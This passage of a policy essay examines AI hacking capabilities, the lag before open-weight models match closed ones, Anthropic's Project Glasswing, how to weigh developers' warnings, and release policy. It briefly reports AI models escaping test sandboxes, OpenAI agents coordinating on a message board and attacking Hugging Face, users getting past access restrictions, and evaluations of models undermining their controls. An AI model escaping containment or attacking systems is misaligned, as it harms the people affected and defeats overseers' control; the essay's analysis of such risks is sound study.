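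The two ends of the newer range come from different tests. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

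Price matters too, especially to opportunistic attackers. At advertised rates, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open model.

Release lag differs from Commey's λ, because an attacker may steal a model sooner or take months to put a published one to use. The lag does set a rough upper limit on what one developer can achieve by waiting, because once a rival publishes comparable weights, attackers and defenders can download them on the same day. Commey's equations don't allow for such a shared event, since each group's wait is independent of the other's.

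Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialized chips. A small hospital is unlikely to have them, but a criminal group with money could rent them.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, were much better at hacking than their predecessors, so AISI warned that its estimate might not predict how soon open models would catch up. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 that July suggested that open models were still far behind closed ones. Kimi K3 scored less than half as well on browser flaws and completed the simulated network attack only once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times.

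UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their tests, and they based their overall rating of its hacking ability on the 41 browser flaws alone.

The Decoder suggests that *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another, may explain why Kimi K3 trailed. If so, a developer that withholds a model's hacking skills also withholds the outputs rivals would learn them from. Everyone would then wait longer for a comparable model. People can easily miss this effect if they treat a rival's progress as fixed.

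The gap that looked wide in July closed within months. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's next model, with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on new simulated networks with stronger defenses. Moonshot had published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5. On one network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network, and K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks.

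According to Maier (2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. Either the reduction was modest or it made little difference to attacks on whole networks. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held, while the hacking ability of models that anyone can download has risen.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The best real test of giving defenders a head start began on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the company did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million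 to open-source security groups.

Anthropic said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw.

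AISI tested the model independently, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving quickly. The model continued the existing trend on small, self-contained hacking puzzles. It improved more on simulated attacks with many steps, and was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks.

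### Doubts about how unusual the model was

If older models could do much the same, withholding Mythos Preview denied attackers very little. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, identifies whether they could as the main dispute and notes that the security expert Bruce Schneier even called the announcement a marketing stunt. Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and said that smaller or cheaper models could get similar results, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

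Finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack are different skills, and the critics have a stronger case about finding flaws. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, compiles the public evidence. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarizes AI research, the paper found a real and large jump in developing attacks, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and well past GPT-5.5. The gain in finding flaws was unclear, because Glasswing's partners were also spending far more on the search. A large team with an older model and the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

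Headline comparisons of models can miss differences that practitioners notice. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a person who said that Mythos Preview found more than earlier models did, even with simpler instructions. Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, valued how quickly it scanned large amounts of code and how it helped reduce false alarms. If less skilled people can get good results, the model matters most to opportunists, the attackers with the fewest alternatives. An expert who could already get an older model to find a flaw would gain less.

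Rob Wiblin's *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* illustrates how unsettled informed opinion was. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. When critics accused him of alarmism, he replied that he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities.

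By June, GPT-5.5 was publicly available with safeguards, so attackers' access to this level of skill did not depend on Anthropic's decision alone. Even so, the outside tests make it hard to dismiss the announcement as publicity. Anthropic seems to have been right that the model was a large advance in attack capability, but it seems to have had weaker grounds for implying that nobody else could have found the flaws.

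### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until defenders fix it. An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

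Fixes came more slowly for open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects, and the model estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14%. Including another 827 that Anthropic knew of but hadn't yet reported, maintainers had fixed about 6%.

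The low figure has some innocent explanations. Developers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of the reports were recent. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic concedes that overload was a problem too, and some maintainers who couldn't keep up asked it to send reports more slowly. By contrast, companies using a public Claude model to scan their own code, which they could change without waiting for a volunteer, had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

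These figures allow a rough estimate of μ. If Anthropic sent its 530 reports at a steady pace between April 7 and May 22, and maintainers worked at a constant rate, then fixing 14% of them implies a rate of about 2.5 a year, which is also Commey's starting value. The true rate could be lower, since Anthropic had been scanning for several months and may have sent some reports earlier. A patch also protects people only after they install it. If installation took as long as the repair, the effective rate would be roughly 1.25, and the chance of success in Commey's one-year window would fall from about 0.70 to about 0.50.

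Governments and companies have tried to speed up this stage. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found by AI and passes them to the right defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a $35 million fund for open-source security, created in August and made up of credits for using Claude. Credits can help a project write and test patches, but they don't pay the volunteers who review them.

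### What happened to access

Anthropic widened the program in stages. It announced on June 2, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that it was adding about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Other organizations were still seeking access. Organizations had spent two months lobbying for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A week after the expansion, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public, with filters that blocked most security work, and Mythos 5, with fewer restrictions, for vetted users. OpenAI already had a similar two-tier arrangement.

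People can get around access restrictions. The security blog Propelex (2026) mentions that a group of users of the chat service Discord got into the early preview without permission, though it does not indicate that they did any damage.

A government can also cut off defenders' access to a model. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government apparently believed that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

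The US government lifted the order on June 30, after allowing a limited return of Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Access resumed the next day. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. They conclude that countries without a leading AI company should negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a reserve. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so it probably did little lasting damage to the repair work. But it showed that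 a policy meant to delay attackers can abruptly delay defenders instead, while anyone with an open or stolen model keeps working.

Anthropic expanded access again on August 21, when it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. Customers received a list of flaws and suggested repairs but couldn't give the model instructions directly, which made misuse harder. In October, Anthropic opened a wider program with three levels of access for security professionals. Mythos 5.2 followed in November and escaped from closed test environments less often, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

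### Whether the window did its job

The window was shorter than Anthropic expected. In June, the company predicted that many other developers would have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had reached that level when its weights came out. By that judgment, the first comparable open model arrived about five months after April 7, near the middle of AISI's range.

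| Who | When they could use a model at about this level | Delay after April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing's first 50 or so partners | April or earlier | None |
| About 150 more organizations | June | 2 months |
| Anthropic's business customers, through a scanning tool | August 21 | 4½ months |
| Anyone able to run GLM-5.3, including attackers | By September | 5 months |
| Security professionals, through Anthropic's wider program | October 6 | 6 months |

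About 200 organizations got a head start. Most other defenders had to wait nearly as long as the attackers did, and some who wanted to work with Mythos directly had to wait longer. This is close to the outcome Commey worries about, though excluded defenders could use GPT-5.5 and other public models in the meantime.

The table understates the benefit to those defenders because they could gain from the model without using it. When Microsoft or Mozilla repairs its software, everybody who installs the update is safer. Anthropic chose its partners for this reason, and estimated that a major attack on most of those it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. A few hundred well-chosen organizations can protect a large share of the world's computers, but they can't repair a small company's custom software or make a neglected hospital install its updates.

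Five months was probably too short to finish the work. At the rate estimated from Anthropic's May figures, maintainers would have fixed about 65% of the reported flaws in that time. If installing the patches halves the effective rate, the share falls to about 40%. Neither figure includes the flaws that Anthropic had found but not yet reported. A joint report by three security organizations, cited by CyberScoop, also concluded that organizations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

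The events after GLM-5.3 came out are harder to interpret. In early October, Lambert, who writes about open models, saw little sign of new harm and argued that even an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine. A rush of newly disclosed critical flaws, which some people called "Black October", and more reports of successful hacks followed. By October 30 he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive overhaul of how the industry works with software. He also described how researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in Firefox, even though Mozilla had already fixed many flaws in that browser. Software changes constantly and users update late, so one round of fixes can't make software permanently safe.

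Two explanations fit the absence of a catastrophe equally well. Glasswing's partners may have fixed the most dangerous flaws in time, or the danger may never have been as great as Anthropic feared. Investigators could begin to tell which is right by checking the flaws that attackers have exploited since September against Glasswing's records. If partners had found and fixed many similar flaws in the same products by then, the head start probably prevented attacks. If attackers mostly used flaws that Anthropic had reported and nobody had patched, defenders had extra time but couldn't act quickly enough. If attackers mostly relied on old passwords and machines that had missed years of updates, holding back Mythos Preview made little difference to them.

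## How far developers' fear should change an outsider's mind

Nobody outside the companies can test the models that frighten developers most, so outsiders have to decide how much weight to give the fear itself. A warning is evidence of danger only if people would be more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. The *likelihood ratio*, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how strong that evidence is. If developers would be twice as likely to warn about a dangerous model as about a safe one, the ratio is 2. If they would be equally likely to warn about either, the ratio is 1, and the warning should not change an outsider's mind.

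### What a warning is worth

Suppose an outsider starts by thinking there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19. A warning that is twice as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe doubles the odds to 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. Five such warnings, if independent, raise the odds to 32 to 19, or about 63%. But if four of the five speakers are only repeating the first, the outsider should stay at 9.5%.

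Most real groups of speakers fall between these extremes. Suppose each later speaker would agree with the first 90% of the time if the danger is real and 80% of the time if it isn't. Each later warning then multiplies the odds by only 1.125, and all five warnings together raise the outsider's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 5% to about 14%.

All of these numbers are invented, including the starting point, which strongly affects the result. Someone who starts at 0.1% reaches only about 3% after five independent warnings. Two people can therefore give the same testimony the same weight and still disagree about the danger.

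A speaker's motives change the ratio. Suppose 60% of developers would sincerely fear a dangerous model, and 20% would sincerely fear a safe one.

| Who gives a warning | Chance of a warning if the model is dangerous | Chance if it is safe | Likelihood ratio | What 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who is sincerely afraid | 60% | 20% | 3 | 13.6% |
| The same people, plus half of the rest for publicity | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 6.6% |
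| Everyone, because warnings sell | 100% | 100% | 1 | 5% |
| A third of those who are sincerely afraid, because speaking is expensive | 20% | 6.7% | 3 | 13.6% |

A marketing motive lowers the ratio by adding warnings that people would give whether or not the danger was real. The risk of a large personal loss, like the one Daniel Kokotajlo faced at OpenAI, raises it by deterring those people. In this example, that risk can't raise the ratio above 3, because it removes insincere warnings but not honest mistakes. It could raise the ratio further if the people with the firmest convictions also had the best grounds for them.

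A developer's silence is also evidence. In the first row, it halves the odds of danger, since 40% would stay silent about a dangerous model and 80% about a safe one. In the last row, silence barely changes the odds, because most frightened people would keep quiet anyway. Signers of the July 2026 petition risked little, so it is fair to give some weight to the fact that most employees didn't sign, though some may have disliked the wording.

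### How a non-expert can judge experts

An outsider can't look up these ratios. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He suggested five kinds of evidence: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with each side, what credentials they hold, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

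A novice usually can't check the technical premises of an argument, but can see whether one side keeps answering objections that the other leaves unanswered. Goldman treats this as a sign of expertise, though an unreliable one, because a practiced debater can seem better informed than he is. Neither camp clearly wins by this test. Yann LeCun's claim that the July agents only did what they were asked has held up poorly against the investigators' account. Narayanan and Kapoor have done better, because they answer the main arguments for fear and name some evidence that would change their minds.

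Credentials don't help much either in deciding whom to believe. LeCun shares his Turing Award with two people who are deeply worried, and winning an award for work on neural networks doesn't show that someone can judge catastrophic risk.

On interests, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If AI companies are like drug companies, we should expect the research they fund to favor their products. In that case, a developer that calls its model dangerous deserves more attention than one that calls its model safe, unless such warnings also help the company commercially.

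Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through a whole field, because novices can hardly see it. Researchers competing for money may get used to overstating their findings to outsiders. People who work on AI safety benefit when others take the danger seriously, just as people who sell AI benefit when others trust it.

Goldman's most relevant point here is about how much weight to give the number of people who agree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement is no extra evidence, however many followers there are and however reliable the guru is. Goldman shows that this holds even if a follower agrees only some of the time. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

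The second person can meet that condition by reaching the conclusion separately, such as through another experiment, or by examining the first person's reasons while being ready to reject them. The outside tests of Claude Mythos Preview are an example of the first, though they bear on its hacking ability and not on catastrophe in general. Dario Amodei's change of mind since his 2013 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky is closer to the second, though his stake in Anthropic makes it somewhat weaker evidence.

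Using these tests well takes some expertise, and an outsider who already favors one side can easily conclude that its debaters are better. Independence is easier to check, because researchers have surveyed people who work on AI outside the leading companies.

### What other AI researchers think

The largest body of evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that studies the future of AI. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The results appeared in 2026. Alexander cites this survey, in which over half of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a comparable disaster. He adds that 72% wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority.

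The question also covered "permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, in which people could survive but lose control of their future for good. So it is wrong to report the answers as the chance that everyone dies.

The previous round, in 2023, shows more clearly how widely opinions differ. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to the same wording was 5% and the average was 16.2%. The average was that far above the median because a minority gave very high figures. AI Impacts also tried other wordings, and Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the share who gave at least 10% varied from 38% to 51%.

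In that round, AI Impacts reached 18,459 people by email, and 2,778 of them (15%) answered at least one question. A reader of Grace's (2024) summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who weren't worried may not have opened the survey. The effect could be large. If half of the respondents were worried, but worried researchers were twice as likely to respond, then only a third of all the researchers were worried. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most of the groups they could compare responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about those groups but doesn't rule out a difference in opinion between people who answered and people who didn't.

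Self-selection can greatly skew a survey's results. In an extreme case, the organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. A survey that most people ignore may have a milder form of the same bias.

Critics have also objected to the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey leaned toward alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four wordings of the extinction question gave similar answers. But researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on wording. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), their median date for machines taking over human work differed by more than 69 years between a question about "full automation of labor" and one about machines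 that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. People whose answers change that much probably don't have a settled estimate.

Even an unbiased survey wouldn't make researchers' warnings independent. Suppose 800 researchers each gave an independent warning with a likelihood ratio of 1.01, which is almost worthless as evidence. Together, the warnings would raise an outsider's probability from 5% to over 99%. Nobody should accept that result, because the researchers read the same papers and headlines, and the calmer answers of others count against the warnings. A survey is better evidence that the fear extends beyond one company or community than that the fear is correct.

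### What worries them most

A different question produced very different results. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues led a study from University College London, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). In the summer of 2024, they invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to a survey, and they analyzed 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the answers.

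| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a correction to the attention that extinction gets. But it doesn't contradict AI Impacts' findings, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry most about scams, which are already happening. The UCL-led survey also had an even lower response rate, 7.6%, so its respondents may not represent the whole field. Still, most of them didn't think of extinction first when nobody suggested it. On the whole they were optimistic, and only 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

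O'Donovan and colleagues take their most useful point for judging developers from the sociology of technology, which predicts that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed. Those who build something know how often it fails and how much of it they don't understand. If this is right, an executive's or investor's confident estimate deserves less weight than an engineer's hesitant one, whether the estimate is frightening or comforting. O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support the idea, but they mostly compared researchers with the general public, who are several steps removed, so the survey is a weak test.

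Insiders' estimates suggest that working close to the technology does not bring agreement. Besides Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher figures: about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Some of the gap comes from different conditions and time periods, but the numbers would probably be closer together if inside knowledge settled the question.

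Interviews reveal details that multiple-choice answers leave out. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that progress would then explode.

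This split counts somewhat against Alexander's claim that outside experts are just as worried as insiders, at least about that scenario. Company researchers may differ from academics because they have seen evidence that academics haven't, or because they have absorbed their colleagues' expectations. Academics have a bias too. An academic's essay, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), says that earlier researchers promised too much, and that the damage to the field's reputation in the "AI winters" that followed made their successors wary of speculation. Academics who decline to predict catastrophe may be acting on that wariness, so their caution is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

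Signatures are harder to interpret than either. In interviews and questionnaires, 37 signers of the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause explained why they had signed. They all thought that companies were developing and deploying advanced AI too fast, but many neither expected nor supported a pause, and many weren't mainly worried about extinction. Some hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down. Treating each signature as a separate warning of extinction therefore overstates how many people gave that warning.

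### GPT-2 and the record of past warnings

Goldman thinks a track record may be a novice's best evidence. People who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer's prediction came true, and an astronomer who is repeatedly right has shown some expertise. By Todd's count, company leaders have a fairly good record of predicting AI capabilities. For predictions of danger, the case critics raise most often is GPT-2.

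In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation and spam. It released a small version first and larger ones over the following months, then published the full weights in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. No disaster followed, and far more capable text generators are now in everyday use.

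*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* grants that Anthropic's caution in 2026 might be justified, but compares the company's announcement with another and finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in both.

Alexander describes Amodei, then at OpenAI, as anxious to the point of paranoia and "constantly insisting that their work was too dangerous to release". This is good evidence that Amodei's fear is sincere, but it also makes his warnings weaker evidence that a particular model is dangerous. Someone who thinks every model is too dangerous tells listeners little when he says so about the latest one. A warning from someone who has often called models safe would be stronger evidence.

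Still, one false alarm is only weak evidence that a developer lacks foresight. If a developer's warnings come true one time in ten, a single false alarm hardly distinguishes it from a developer that is always wrong. It takes about seven in a row to halve the odds that the developer has any foresight. A single false alarm would count for much more against a developer whose warnings were supposed to come true half the time. OpenAI was closer to the one-in-ten case, since it had expressed a concern about possible misuse and used the delay to look for it.

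The warning is also hard to judge. OpenAI seems to have been wrong about the model but partly right about the kind of harm, since criminals now use AI-generated text in scams. The delay may have done some good, or there may have been little harm to prevent. Fear of harmful text in 2019 is also a poor guide to fear of automated hacking in 2026. Outside testers could check the later fear by measuring what Mythos Preview could do.

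A fair record would also include dangers that developers failed to foresee, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents used before they attacked Hugging Face. Counting GPT-2 but not that episode would make developers seem only to overestimate danger.

### The step from risk to policy

An outsider who weighs all this may conclude that a model is risky. But the developers' testimony doesn't also establish that the developer should withhold the model, or that the developer should be the one to decide.

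Developers' fear can change an outsider's estimate of the risk of releasing a model, but whether to withhold the model also depends on things an outsider can't learn from that fear, such as what attackers can already get and what defenders would lose by waiting. Suppose an outsider put the chance that a release would lead to grave harm at 5%, and the developers' warnings raised it to 9.5%. If a rival will soon publish something similar, withholding the model might remove only a fifth of that risk, leaving 7.6%. That reduction could still matter a great deal if the harm were a pandemic, but much less if it were a rise in spam.

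Two of the best-known warnings, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023) and the July petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), don't ask any company to hold back a model. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) favored slowing or stopping frontier development, but that is a view about building models rather than releasing them. People can also fear misuse and still want open release. Malicious use was the most common worry in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, yet most respondents wanted advanced models to be open source, a term the survey didn't define.

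Evidence can be good enough to persuade one person without being good enough to justify a rule for everybody. In *Science and speculation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) compares science to a court, which throws out some good evidence, such as a rumor or a defendant's shifty manner, because people can't agree on how much weight to give it. She is much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but has some sympathy for their view that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. People can't agree on how much weight to give developers' fear either, so an outsider can reasonably be moved by it while asking for test results and incident reports before supporting a law.

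Such evidence may come too late. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, and Cotra reckons that scientists took about 80 years to reach something like a consensus. If Amodei's timetable for AI is even roughly right, governments don't have that long, so they may have to act on weaker evidence than they would like. This supports cheap, reversible measures more strongly than expensive ones that would be hard to undo.

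The danger of advanced AI doesn't by itself justify trusting the companies to decide, and some of the evidence for that danger is a reason not to trust them. The attack on Hugging Face gives outsiders more reason both to fear advanced models and to doubt that OpenAI can manage them alone. A company that keeps a dangerous model to itself also keeps whatever advantage the model brings. In interviews with Field and colleagues, researchers most often raised this concern, that power would become concentrated and that AI would speed up its own progress in secret. They disagreed about remedies, and some thought certain remedies might be worse than the problem. Someone who takes their fear seriously has a reason to want outsiders inside the companies, checking what the developers see.

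## What a responsible release policy would require

Governments can act on developers' fear without letting developers control the response. A responsible policy would take effect when somebody first has reason to think a model is dangerous, well before release, and would continue to apply after the public has the model.

### A threshold that triggers review

Most AI models need no special review, so a policy first has to pick out the few that do. Lawmakers have mostly relied on measures of size, such as revenue and computing power. New York's RAISE Act, for example, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These measures are easy to apply, but they become poorer guides to danger as training methods improve.

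A policy can instead set thresholds based on what a model can do. OpenAI uses two, "High" and "Critical". Its *Path to Astra* defines a model as Critical for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at this level. OpenAI can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before a High model is released, and during development as well for a Critical one.

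Nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold without testing it, so a workable rule could require a few days of automated tests for any model trained with more than a modest amount of computing. Only models with high scores would need a full review. The developer would repeat the tests after any important change to the model, its tools or how people access it, including a decision to publish the weights of a hosted model.

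### Testing what an attacker could make of it

Testers should ask what the worst plausible user could get out of the model. For a hosted model, that user might be a patient criminal with stolen accounts who knows the common ways to get past filters. For an open-weight model, that user is someone who can alter the model, as OpenAI assumed when it retrained gpt-oss.

The fullest guidance on such testing is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which appeared in November 2026. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, wrote it with the developer Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The framework divides possible attackers into four groups, from ordinary users to teams with about as much money and skill as the model's developer. It bases its testing standard on the last group, even though very few people belong to it, because a skilled team can publish an altered model that anyone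 can download.

Questioning the original model can miss what an altered version could do, so Concordia AI and Z.AI want auditors to have the weights, which would let them retrain the model, edit it directly or merge it with others. They report that current safeguards usually fail such tests. Some developers try to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have undone the best of these methods by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving the knowledge out of the training data works better, though an attacker can sometimes get around this by including the missing facts with the question.

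### Why open weights need a lower threshold

Concordia AI and Z.AI conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Publishing the weights greatly increases the risk from the first two factors, even though the model itself stays the same.

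Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country will tolerate 20 extra serious break-ins a year from any one model. If safeguards on a hosted model prevent 90% of the misuse, a company could offer a model that would cause up to 200 break-ins a year without safeguards. If safeguards on published weights prevent only 10%, the limit for an open model is about 22. Better defenses would raise both limits, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable in two years.

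The framework sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Judgment | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even after other people have altered the model | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for signs of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Releases the model in stages, limits it to approved users, or hosts it while deciding whether to publish |
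| Red | The model crosses a line set in advance for cyberattacks, biological weapons or another grave danger | Suspends or postpones the release |

The yellow zone is the difficult one because the usual safeguards for moderate risk, identity checks and filters, stop working once a model is published. Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest intermediate steps, such as letting only approved users download the model. This would suit a moderately risky model better than a very dangerous one, since a single approved user could leak it.

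Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through Z.AI's servers, and finally the company published the weights. Even so, it published a model that rivaled Claude Mythos Preview at building attack tools. Stages protect people only if a bad result at one stage can prevent the next, so a developer should write down beforehand which results would stop the release.

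The framework also omits loss of control from its list of risks that open release makes worse, because Concordia AI and Z.AI found no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk. They are right that there is little direct evidence, but the attack on Hugging Face by agents without their usual filters is a reason for caution.

### Outside evaluators

A developer that evaluates its own models has a reason to be lenient. One remedy is the *embedded evaluator*, an outside examiner with employee-like access who can read internal records, question staff and observe unreleased models in use. Amodei wrote in November that this work had begun at Anthropic, as he had promised. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

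OpenAI's steps so far are narrower. On November 16, it announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception.

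NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's safety program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but is glad the program exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said in early December that OpenAI had narrowed its access, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users.

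Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Every evaluator should have that right, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a clean report means the evaluators found nothing or the company didn't let them look. OpenAI's protocol also provides for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. If those periods are long enough, they would partly answer Karpf's objection that evaluators will want jobs at the companies they examine.

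Amodei proposed in June that either a government agency or private firms under government inspection could do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that there are only about five leading developers, so a government body might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. But a government body would need enough staff. The institute criticizes one proposed federal framework that would require CAISI to test each model before release but wouldn't let it block the release, and would let the developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

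Such a deadline is tolerable for a hosted model, which the developer can still withdraw. Waiting until the tests are finished would be safer for very capable open weights. The law could make officials justify any long delay to a court, so that they can't block a model by doing nothing.

### A safety case, and someone who can refuse it

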